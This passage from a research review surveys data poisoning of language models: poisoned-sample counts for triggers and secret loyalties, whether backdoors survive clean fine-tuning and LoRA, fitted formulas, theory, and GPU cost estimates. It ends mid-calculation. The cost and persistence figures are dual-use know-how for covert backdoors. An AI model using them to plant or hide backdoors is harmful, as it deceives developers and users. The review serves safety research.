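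| Misalignment under special instructions | Qwen3-8B | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 15.7% of answers, against 4.3% originally |
| 19th-century style for one user | Qwen3-8B | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 71.9% of answers |
| Preference for an invented vendor | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,372 conversations | 59.3% of choices, against 16.7% by chance |
| Encouragement favouring a politician | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 32B | About 39,000 positive, 21,000 negative | Activation of about 70% |

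The amount of data needed does not rise steadily with the complexity of the behaviour. A broad change of style took fewer poisoned examples than a fixed sentence, although it also needed thousands of clean ones. The amounts vary partly because the teams defined success differently. If Lamerton and Roger had aimed for an activation rate of 15 per cent, a few hundred conversations might have been enough, but they did not report results with so little data.

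The ratio between the two kinds of example also varied widely. Clarke and colleagues used 33 clean examples for every poisoned one in the bird-name experiment, and Betley and colleagues used the same ratio for their persona. Lamerton and Roger used almost twice as many positive examples as negative ones. They may therefore have been able to train in the loyalty with far fewer positive examples, even if they needed most of the negative ones.

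The loyalties in these experiments all covered a narrow range of actions, and most were also meant to apply only under narrow conditions. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, it is still an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal. The figures for narrow loyalties are a poor guide to how much compute and data that would take. Such a model would not need an example of every action, but it would have to act on its loyalty in unfamiliar situations, where Lamerton and Roger's models often failed to do so.

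## What later training removes and what persistence costs

Most of the sample counts in these experiments come from models tested immediately after the behaviour was implanted. A behaviour implanted by an outsider also has to survive the developer's later training, which may take far more poisoned data than implanting it.

The two costs differ because clean data rarely contains the trigger, so later training weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of weight changes made for other purposes. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how large those changes are and whether they affect the same behaviour.

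### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this question in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and exploitable code when it gave the next year. The second made a model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering when a fixed marker came before the user's message.

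The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so similar but wrong triggers set it off less often. A tester would have seen fewer signs of the backdoor even though it was still there.

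In their summary, Souly and colleagues describe the backdoors as especially persistent in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, which write out their thinking in text hidden from the user before they answer. They also note that fine-tuning was the most effective of the three removal methods.

These results provide little evidence about small doses of poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues implanted the behaviour entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Few attackers who can only contribute samples would have that much influence at that stage.

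### A replication on Llama models

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors that lasted, but they used smaller models and fewer samples. A team therefore copied the fixed-marker backdoor as closely as it could and reported the results in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website. The team trained three versions of Llama-3.3-70B on 470,000 samples each, and two of Llama-3.1-8B, one on 444,000 samples and the other on 100,000. Half of the samples contained the trigger. The backdoor initially worked 100 per cent of the time in all five models.

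The team tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, both using LoRA and the same harmless prompts. One trained the model to give ordinary helpful answers written by another language model, and the other trained it to answer like a pirate. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate answers stopped it in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. The other smaller model kept its backdoor under both treatments, even when the team retrained all its weights.

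That last model was also the cheapest to make. It had trained on 50,000 poisoned samples and as many clean ones, with 37 million tokens of output. By the 6 × N × D rule, and leaving out the prompts, this comes to:

6 × 8 billion × 37 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The same calculation gives 5.7 × 10¹⁹ to 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter models, at least 30 times as much. Across different models, backdoors implanted with more compute did not always last longer. Within the 70-billion-parameter runs, however, copies saved later in the poisoning were generally harder to clean than earlier ones.

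Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor instead of removing it. When the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the hostile phrase came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor also faded early in the clean training and returned as the same training continued. A success rate of zero at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

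For removal, the team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost some general ability. With a learning rate one-third as high, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to work on the larger models.

Some of the replication's results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Backdoors built with hidden reasoning were less durable than those built without it, and there was weak evidence that the smaller model's backdoor lasted longer. However, *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only fine-tuning. The team also tested three backdoored models that others had trained, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. The team concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

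### Pretraining poison that outlasts fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues studied persistence in models poisoned from the start of their training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned every model on clean example answers and gave it preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Both stages included safety data. They tested four payloads:

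| Payload | Trigger | Result after all later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the hidden prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the chosen answer |

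They counted a behaviour as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so even a slight preference would count for the last payload. Graf and colleagues later found that instruction tuning removed most of a similar preference, though a small part may have survived.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish payload at lower doses. It persisted about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent as at the full dose. The lowest rate at which it clearly persisted was 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens, and the next rate down was 0.0001 per cent, or 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents that produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two doses. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a lasting effect, and the documents in the two studies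 also had different designs.

The models had also received only about 5 per cent of the usual pretraining for their architecture, which may explain why the third payload failed. After the trigger, they often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so they may never have learned the behaviour well enough for safety training to remove it.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments used about 175 zettaFLOP, or 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP. They pretrained models of five sizes under seven poisoning settings, which makes 35 runs, and the 6 × N × D rule gives a total of about 6.1 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing that total by the 35 per cent of peak speed that the hardware reached gives almost exactly 1.75 × 10²³. Their estimate therefore seems to count the calculations the processors could have performed at peak speed, rather than those they did perform. Both figures measure the compute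 used for the whole study rather than the compute needed for an attack.

Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor after each stage of later training. Once it had survived fine-tuning, the later stages changed its success rate little. In the 4-billion-parameter model with about 500,000 poisoned documents and the file-path trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With the rare-string trigger, the rates after the same stages were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent.

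### How quickly clean data wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues measured backdoor removal in three settings, and the amount of clean data needed differed greatly between them. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned samples at the start, then on harmless conversations. After 100,000 of these conversations, the model complied with almost no harmful requests containing the trigger, regardless of how many poisoned samples it had seen.

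The second experiment used two GPT-3.5-Turbo models that switched to German after a trigger, one trained on 90 poisoned samples and the other on 180. Both were then fine-tuned on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the backdoor. Between 50 and 100 of these samples sharply weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more its success rate was below 30 per cent, though it did not reach zero. Similar fine-tuning on 2,000 samples nearly eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia, and it worked equally well whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 ordinary instruction examples.

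Continued pretraining removed the backdoor much more slowly. The team trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches, then resumed its original clean training for about 1,000 batches, or roughly a million samples. The backdoor's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase removed about the same number of percentage points. A backdoor that decays this way loses most of its strength early but can persist weakly for a long time.

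A backdoor's strength when the poisoning ends doesn't show how long it will last. In a separate set of Pythia runs, three backdoors that all began near 100 per cent decayed at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues declined to draw a general rule from three cases.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a developer builds a programming agent on a model that already has a backdoor. The researchers implanted a harmful command in three Qwen coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples, one triggered and one clean in each pair. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work, and afterward trained them with reinforcement learning on other programming tasks.

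| Model size | After implanting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of a point or two are not meaningful. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's rate, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. Further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data lowered the rate again but did not bring it to zero. A backdoor that still works on 7 per cent of triggered inputs could matter in an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly.

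### Why the results disagree

How well a backdoor survives later training probably depends most on whether that training contradicts the payload. About 100 English answers to German questions seriously damaged a German backdoor, while erasing the Llama backdoor took up to 100,000 unrelated conversations. The models and payloads also differed, so the type of training may not account for the whole factor of 1,000. The same pattern may appear within the work of Zhang and colleagues, where every model received examples of refusing harmful requests and none received examples that contradict the gibberish payload. Pirate training also fits the pattern, because it changes the style of every answer, and the replication team suspects that the new style carried over to inputs with the trigger.

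A developer can rarely use this, because writing examples that contradict a payload requires some idea of what the payload is. Safety training covers harmful requests in general, but would not normally include anything that contradicts a preference for one tea company.

The type of later training also matters. In fine-tuning, the model learns from answers that someone else has written, which can change its weights a lot. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own answers, so if the trigger never comes up, the payload never appears and can't be penalised. This would explain why the rates reported by Zhan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues barely changed during reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that clean reinforcement learning can even strengthen a nearly dormant backdoor when the hidden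 behaviour happens to earn reward.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Persistence grew with size in *Sleeper Agents*, and final success grew with size in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, who suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models might also have learned the association better initially. Zhan and colleagues found no trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters, but their largest model uses only part of its network for each token, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. There was weak evidence in the Llama replication that persistence falls with size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but they saw no clear pattern for the other payloads.

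It is even harder to tell whether poison from pretraining lasts longer than poison from fine-tuning, because the amounts of poisoned data were so different. Hu and colleagues' most successful backdoor came from about 500,000 documents, while the GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoors came from at most 180 samples. None of these teams implanted the same behaviour at both stages with the same amount of poisoned data and then applied the same later training.

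### Why clean LoRA training can leave a backdoor in place

Many people who download an open-weight model adapt it with LoRA, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested how well each method removes a backdoor. Luong and Chen used 1,500 poisoned samples to train a Llama model and two older language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, to give a chosen label whenever a trigger appeared. They then trained the models on clean data for three classification tasks. The table averages their results over the three models and two triggers.

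| Clean training task | Success after full fine-tuning | Success after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36% | 98% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 55% | 96% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 100% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor, but LoRA rarely did. Neither method weakened it when the later training used the grammar task, possibly because that task is quite different from the film reviews the team used to implant the backdoor.

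Other researchers had blamed LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is the size and direction of the change. LoRA adds γBA to the original weights W, and the added part has to outweigh the backdoor's pull towards the wrong label. For a simple linear classifier, they derive a condition for this to happen:

γ > (b ÷ a) × (σ(W) ÷ σ(BA))

Here σ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. The number b measures how strongly the backdoor favours the attacker's label. The number a measures how strongly the LoRA update favours the correct label, after subtracting any weakening caused by the trigger. If σ(W) were 20 times σ(BA), with b at 0.5 and a at 0.25, γ would have to exceed 40.

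In the BERT and RoBERTa models, the LoRA updates had far smaller singular values than the original weights. These models could already do much of the task, so clean training had little to correct and *a* also stayed small. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA update in the Llama model, the backdoor's success rate stayed near its maximum and then fell sharply, as the formula predicts. Very large scaling also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. A modified training method, which strengthens the update and steers it away from the original weights' main directions, cut the backdoor's success rate on film reviews to between 2 and 17 per cent.

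This account fits the Llama replication, where LoRA stopped several backdoors but worked much faster at a higher learning rate, which produces larger updates. It also fits Huo and colleagues' finding that their backdoors barely weakened under clean fine-tuning. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers and the experiments cover only fixed labels, so it is less certain how well the explanation applies to a model that writes text.

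### Which low counts buy a lasting behaviour

The table sets the amount of poison beside what was left after clean training.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90 or 180 samples | 100 opposing samples | Under 30% |
| Harmful command, Qwen 3B to 30B | 2,345 pairs | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 7–20% |
| Gibberish, models up to 7B | 1 million tokens | Fine-tuning, preference training | A clear effect |
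| Hostile phrase, one Llama 8B | 50,000 samples | Ordinary or pirate answers | Not removed |
| Download command, 4B | About 500,000 documents | All three stages | 92.7%, best of 32 |

No behaviour implanted with only tens or hundreds of poisoned examples is known to stay reliable through a developer's full later training. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tried to implant with 250 documents had a success rate of zero by the end of training. Souly and colleagues did not put the models with the better-known 250-document gibberish backdoor through later training, so it is unknown whether that backdoor would last. Gibberish output is the behaviour most likely to last when implanted with few examples, because it persisted in the models of Zhang and colleagues and ordinary safety data doesn't train against it.

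The low counts from fine-tuning can still be enough for a publisher whose users don't train the model again. Lamerton and Roger also measured narrow loyalties without any further training. An outsider who poisons pretraining data can't rely on either set of results.

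## Theory and fitted curves that explain the sample counts

The sample counts reported so far were measured in particular attacks. A formula fitted to them could estimate the count for a dataset on which no attack has been tested, and a theory could explain why the count changes so little as the amount of clean data grows. Researchers have produced several formulas and several theories, but most of the theories describe models far simpler than a language model.

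### Formulas fitted to the measured success rates

Souly and colleagues searched for formulas with symbolic regression, in which an evolutionary algorithm builds candidate equations from numbers, variables and operations such as division and exponentiation, and keeps the ones that fit best. For Llama fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, with n training samples of which β are poisoned, they obtained:

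attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Each extra poisoned sample shrinks the exponent, 0.86^β, by 14 per cent. As the exponent approaches zero, the part containing n approaches 1 and success levels off at 86 per cent. Solving for β gives the number of poisoned samples needed for a chosen success rate:

β = ln(ln n ÷ ln(0.86 ÷ success rate)) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86)

For 70 per cent success, β is about 23 when n is 1,000 and about 27 when n is 100,000. A dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned samples, because n enters the equation through the logarithm of its logarithm. The formula gives 31 for a billion samples, but that is far beyond the range of the data behind it.

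The formula gives clean data a larger role when there is little poison:

| Poisoned samples | Success at n = 1,000 | Success at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

These values come from the equation, which doesn't match every measurement. One Llama model complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests, above the equation's maximum.

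The weak dependence on n also comes partly from the method. Souly and colleagues looked for the simplest equation that included the success rate, the dataset size and the number of poisoned samples, and had an average error below one percentage point. This rule favours equations containing n even if n has no real effect.

The equation for GPT-3.5-Turbo's switch to German has a similar form:

attack success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

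The fitted equation gives 80 per cent success at 32 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and at 37 when n is 100,000. The same paper reports that the model needed between 50 and 90 samples, but the equation gives about 95 per cent success at 50. The researchers do not explain the mismatch. They may have included runs with higher learning rates in the fit, since some of those needed only 20 samples, but this is a guess.

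For Pythia, the fitted equation has no n at all:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The equation gives 80 per cent success when β is about 3. Given the team's other results, three poisoned samples are very unlikely to be enough, so β probably counts batches of 1,024 poisoned samples. On that reading, the equation gives 90 per cent success after four batches, which is consistent with the high success rates the team measured at that point.

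Souly and colleagues call these equations trends rather than laws. They warn that many other functions behave similarly over the range they studied, and that adding or removing a few measurements, or allowing different mathematical operations, can produce a different equation. The equations therefore summarize the experiments but are a poor basis for estimating the data and compute a different attack would need.

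### Why a small share of poison can be enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines why so little poisoned data is needed, using a model small enough to solve exactly. The model is a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share p of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. The attacker has to corrupt more data to raise p, and raising α makes the trigger easier to see.

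Suppose first that the neuron's features are fixed, so training can change only how much weight it gives each input. The poisoned points shift the weights towards the trigger direction by an amount proportional to p × α. A triggered test input lies a distance α along that direction, so the backdoor's effect on it is proportional to p × α². To keep the effect constant as p falls, the attacker must increase α in proportion to p^(−1/2).

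If the neuron can learn a feature, the poison trains it to detect the trigger. The detector squares its input, so it responds much more to large shifts. Training gives it a weight proportional to p × α², and a triggered input produces a squared value of about α². The effect is then proportional to p × α⁴, so α has to grow only as p^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant as p falls.

An attacker who cuts the poisoned share a hundredfold would need to strengthen the trigger by these factors:

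fixed features: 100^(1/2) = 10

learned features: 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2

In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of p, so a defender would hardly notice it when p is small. The attack's success rate stays below 100 per cent however strong the trigger is. For a neuron with 93 per cent accuracy on clean data, the limit is about 98.5 per cent.

Seddik and Seddik confirmed both exponents with poisoned shares between 1 and 36 per cent of one class. They used artificial data, some of it generated to match the averages and spread of three standard image collections. A larger neural network also needed a weaker trigger at every share when its features could change during training.

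### Why this does not yield a constant count

The p^(−1/4) rule is the more relevant of the two because language models learn their own features. It is less closely connected to the near-constant count than Seddik and Seddik suggest when they present it as the theoretical counterpart. If an attacker keeps 250 poisoned documents while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the rule requires a trigger 3.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger datasets. With the trigger's strength fixed, the theory requires a fixed share of poison, so the number of poisoned documents must grow with the dataset.

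The theory and the experiments are compatible if the trigger was stronger than the attack required. If a rare phrase were ten times stronger than necessary, the poisoned share could fall by a factor of 10² (100) with fixed features before the attack failed. With learned features it could fall by a factor of 10⁴ (10,000), and within that range the share would seem not to matter.

Spare strength does not explain the threshold in the number of documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed, even though they made up about nine times as large a share of the standard dataset as the 250 that worked in the 13-billion-parameter model. The models also differed in size, but a theory based only on share would struggle to explain this result. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned samples does not appear in their equations. They leave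 finite datasets to future work.

It isn't clear what trigger strength means for text, either. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, an ordinary-looking file path worked far better than a rare string, even though the rare string might seem like the stronger trigger.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

In the single-neuron model, the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, but a real attacker may be able to make only a small change to an input at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the trigger's test-time strength and varies only its strength in the training data. It studies linear classifiers in which the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples.

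In the simplest case, the trained classifier's sensitivity to the trigger is

h = Aα ÷ (B + Cα²)

where α is the trigger's strength in training and A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoned share. Sensitivity rises until α reaches √(B ÷ C) and then falls. When the training trigger is very strong, the classifier can label the poisoned examples correctly with only a small weight on the trigger direction. That small weight has little effect on the weaker trigger used later. Accuracy on clean inputs rises at the same time, because the poisoned examples interfere less with the rest of training.

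When the share of poison is small, A and C are both proportional to it. Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore raises the best training strength tenfold and reduces the highest achievable sensitivity to a tenth, so an attacker with little poison cannot fully compensate by exaggerating the trigger in training.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. They also found that a trigger works best in the direction where clean data varies least. Seddik and Seddik describe the opposite in their prose, but their formula agrees, since the strength it requires is proportional to the data's standard deviation along the trigger. For language models, the nearest equivalent may be a phrase that ordinary documents almost never contain.

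In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one sufficiently strong poisoned sample can backdoor these simple models, even if the attacker has not seen the rest of the training data. For a linear classifier, the strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with 100 times more data, the guarantee requires a sample about 100 times stronger. The guarantee is conservative, since much weaker samples worked in their experiments. An attacker who can only submit text can't strengthen a sample in a comparable way, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't scale up.

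### Damage to general quality follows a different law

Halder and colleagues measured the damage that poison does to a model's ordinary predictions as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that it roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share p:

Δ ≈ k × p^a

They prove that a should normally equal 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, p. A fully trained clean model sits at a minimum of the loss. Poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to p, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with p².

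Halder and colleagues found that the exponents from their pretraining runs were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that the cause is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme values have a large influence. In a simplified regression model with one such distribution, they derived an exponent of 1 when there is ample data for each dimension of the input and 0.5 when there is not. The link between this model and real language-model training depends on assumptions they have not yet established.

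The exponent determines how quickly the damage disappears as poison becomes rarer. A hundredfold cut in the share reduces the damage by these factors:

| Exponent | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times |

Souly and colleagues showed in fine-tuning experiments that backdoor success does not fall in this way when clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned samples. In a large dataset, the damage to general quality can therefore become too small to measure while the backdoor still works, so a normal perplexity score is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

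Halder and colleagues caution that the power law may not hold for very small shares, which matter most to an attacker who poisons web data.

### The difficulty of the behaviour

None of these theories has a term for how hard the hidden behaviour is to learn. The closest attempt is by Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, who treats a trigger as a rule that the model must learn from labelled examples. Standard learning theory then gives a rough bound on the number of samples, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor:

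samples ≈ d ÷ permitted error

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a model of this kind could label in every possible way. For a language model, d is very large. If it were a billion, a 5 per cent error rate would require about 20 billion samples. The bound has to cover the hardest rule such a model could represent, and actual triggers are much easier to learn. Kaneko acknowledges that the bound is loose at this scale.

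The accompanying experiments are more informative because they vary the trigger rule but not the payload. Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give one fixed reply to certain lists of 16 numbers. Under the easier rule, the reply depended on whether the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 100 triggered examples, the models distinguished triggered lists from others with 53 to 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. With 10,000 examples, accuracy was 86 to 94 per cent.

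The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Accuracy on new lists stayed at about 50 per cent even with 10,000 triggered examples, although the models had memorised most of their training data. Some rules may be impossible to teach with any practical number of samples.

Kaneko also tested triggers made of several strings that all had to appear in the input. Reducing the error to 5 per cent took more samples as the number of strings rose from one to ten. In another test, the trigger was a writing style. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models gave the fixed reply to 76 per cent of inputs in that style and to 18 per cent of other inputs.

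These results are also useful for defence. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule about equally well, so a backdoor that takes few samples to implant also takes few to reconstruct. However, the defender must first obtain examples of triggered inputs, which is usually harder than learning the rule from them.

A narrow loyalty also depends on a combination of conditions, such as a user who is planning a wedding and has not chosen the drinks. Kaneko's results suggest that each added condition raises the number of samples required. But there is no known way to convert "planning a wedding" into an equivalent number of strings, and a pretrained model may already recognise weddings. These experiments also used a fixed reply, so they don't measure how many samples a model needs to learn to write a persuasive recommendation.

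The fitted formulas don't fill this gap, because their constants combine the effects of the payload, the model, the learning rate and the number of weight updates on poisoned data. For example, Pallakonda and colleagues implanted an unauthorised command with about 1,000 poisoned examples. For the GPT-3.5-Turbo equation to give 90 per cent success at that number in a dataset of about 4,000, its constant would have to be 0.996 instead of 0.9. Researchers can't derive that value from theory in advance, so they have to find it by training the backdoor at several doses and measuring the results. Even those measurements are missing for a narrow loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger used roughly the same amount of poisoned data in all their main runs.

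## GPU time, price and share of a full training run

Researchers can't yet predict how many samples a new behaviour needs, but once they have chosen a dataset, they can easily estimate or measure the GPU time and cost of training on it. In most published runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, implanting a hidden behaviour took less than three GPU-hours and would have cost under $10 on rented hardware. An attacker may spend much more on failed attempts, synthetic data and testing, but even the total is usually small compared with the cost of pretraining a large model.

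### Running times

Pallakonda and colleagues implanted their unauthorised-command backdoor using four A100s, a common data-centre GPU. Training took about 25 minutes (1.7 GPU-hours) for the 4-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes (2 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter one. Each model was trained on two passes through 6,362 conversations, half of them poisoned.

The team then added an optional reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded the model for issuing the command only when the trigger was present. This stage used five GPUs for 97 to 181 minutes, or 8 to 15 GPU-hours, but changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Its only measurable benefit was fewer misfires when the model's output was sampled with a lot of randomness. An attacker could skip this stage and save most of the computing time.

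Other hidden behaviours took about as long. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that each of ten LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, five with a hidden behaviour and five controls, took 80 to 150 minutes on a single H100, the A100's faster successor. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) passed preferences from one model to another through lists of numbers. Each experiment took just under an hour on one GPU, including generating 10,000 examples and testing the result.

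Runs on very small datasets finish in minutes. Muhamed and colleagues took about one minute to train and test a model with 360 million parameters, and 3 to 40 minutes on an H200 for one with 8 billion. They also used a commercial fine-tuning service to implant a backdoor in Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Each run took about 10 minutes of active GPU time. A model of that size needs many GPUs, and they don't say how many the service used, so this time can't be converted to GPU-hours.

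Ordinary fine-tuning for a narrow task is a useful comparison because the hardware does the same work whatever the training data contains. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), teaching a model eight classification tasks in sequence took 171 seconds of training at 1 billion parameters and 486 seconds at 8 billion. In *Loop Dropout* (2026), training on school mathematics problems took 12 to 14 minutes at 1.4 billion parameters and 25 to 32 minutes at 2.6 billion. The adapters in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) took longer to train, averaging 3.1 to 3.8 hours on one A100.

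| What the run trained | Model size | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised command | 4B | 4 A100s | 25 min | 1.7 |
| Unauthorised command | 8B | 4 A100s | 30 min | 2.0 |
| Optional reinforcement learning | 4B and 8B | 5 A100s | 97–181 min | 8–15 |
| Hidden behaviours and controls | 8B | 1 H100 | 80–150 min | 1.3–2.5 |
| Fixed-trigger backdoors | 8B | 1 H200 | 3–40 min | 0.05–0.7 |
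| Preference passed on through numbers | 4B–8B | 1 GPU | Just under 1 h | Just under 1 |
| Ordinary: mathematics problems | 1.4B | 1 GPU | 12–14 min | 0.2 |
| Ordinary: mathematics problems | 2.6B | 1 GPU | 25–32 min | 0.4–0.5 |
| Ordinary: agent security | 3B–8B | 1 A100 | 3.1–3.8 h | 3.1–3.8 |

The table omits running times for removing a model's safety training altogether. That is a different task because the model learns to comply with every harmful request, rather than only under a specific condition.

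Model size alone is a poor guide to running time. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), each language-model run took 8 to 24 hours on an A100, although the model had only 0.6 billion parameters. The training method also matters. *Loop Dropout* compares five methods using the same 100,000 examples and adapters of the same rank. Their average times on an H100 ranged from 94 to 445 minutes.

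### Rental prices

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* gives Amazon's on-demand price for a machine with eight A100s as $21.958 an hour, or $2.74 per GPU. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter backdoor run would cost about $5.50 and the reinforcement learning $22 to $41. These are slight underestimates, because Pallakonda and colleagues used A100s with twice as much memory. Amazon rents this machine only as a whole, so someone who used four of its GPUs for half an hour would pay for all eight, or about $11.

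Idle GPUs can greatly raise the price of training. The 108 adapters in the agent-security study took 368.6 GPU-hours in total. Training them cost about $1,012 with all eight GPUs working in parallel, and would have cost $8,093 with one GPU working at a time and the other seven idle.

Small models can be trained on cheaper hardware. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used rented RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, at about $0.81 an hour, to train models to recognise unsafe prompts. Muhamed and colleagues put the cost of 76 GPU-hours at $75 to $150, or $1 to $2 an hour. The same two-hour job could therefore cost from about $2 to $5.50, if the model fits on the cheaper card.

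### Three attacks converted to FLOP

GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable, so a comparison with pretraining requires a count of operations. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format normally used for training. For the 8-billion-parameter backdoor run, the ceiling is:

2 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The true figure must be lower, since no training run keeps its GPUs at peak speed throughout. The amount of text gives a second upper limit. Pallakonda and colleagues limited each conversation to 4,096 tokens, so two passes over 6,362 conversations came to at most 52 million tokens. Training on that many tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the LoRA rule of 4 × N × D.

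The pretraining case needs no assumption about speed. Souly and colleagues put 420,000 poisoned tokens into the 260 billion on which they trained their largest model:

6 × 13 billion × 420,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the whole run would take about 45,000 A100-hours and cost $124,000 at Amazon's price. Training on the poisoned tokens accounts for 20 cents of that, paid by the developer.

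For the narrow loyalty, the conversion depends on the length of the training conversations. Lamerton and Roger passed about 1.35 times over 60,237 conversations. If these averaged 1,500 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 122 million tokens:

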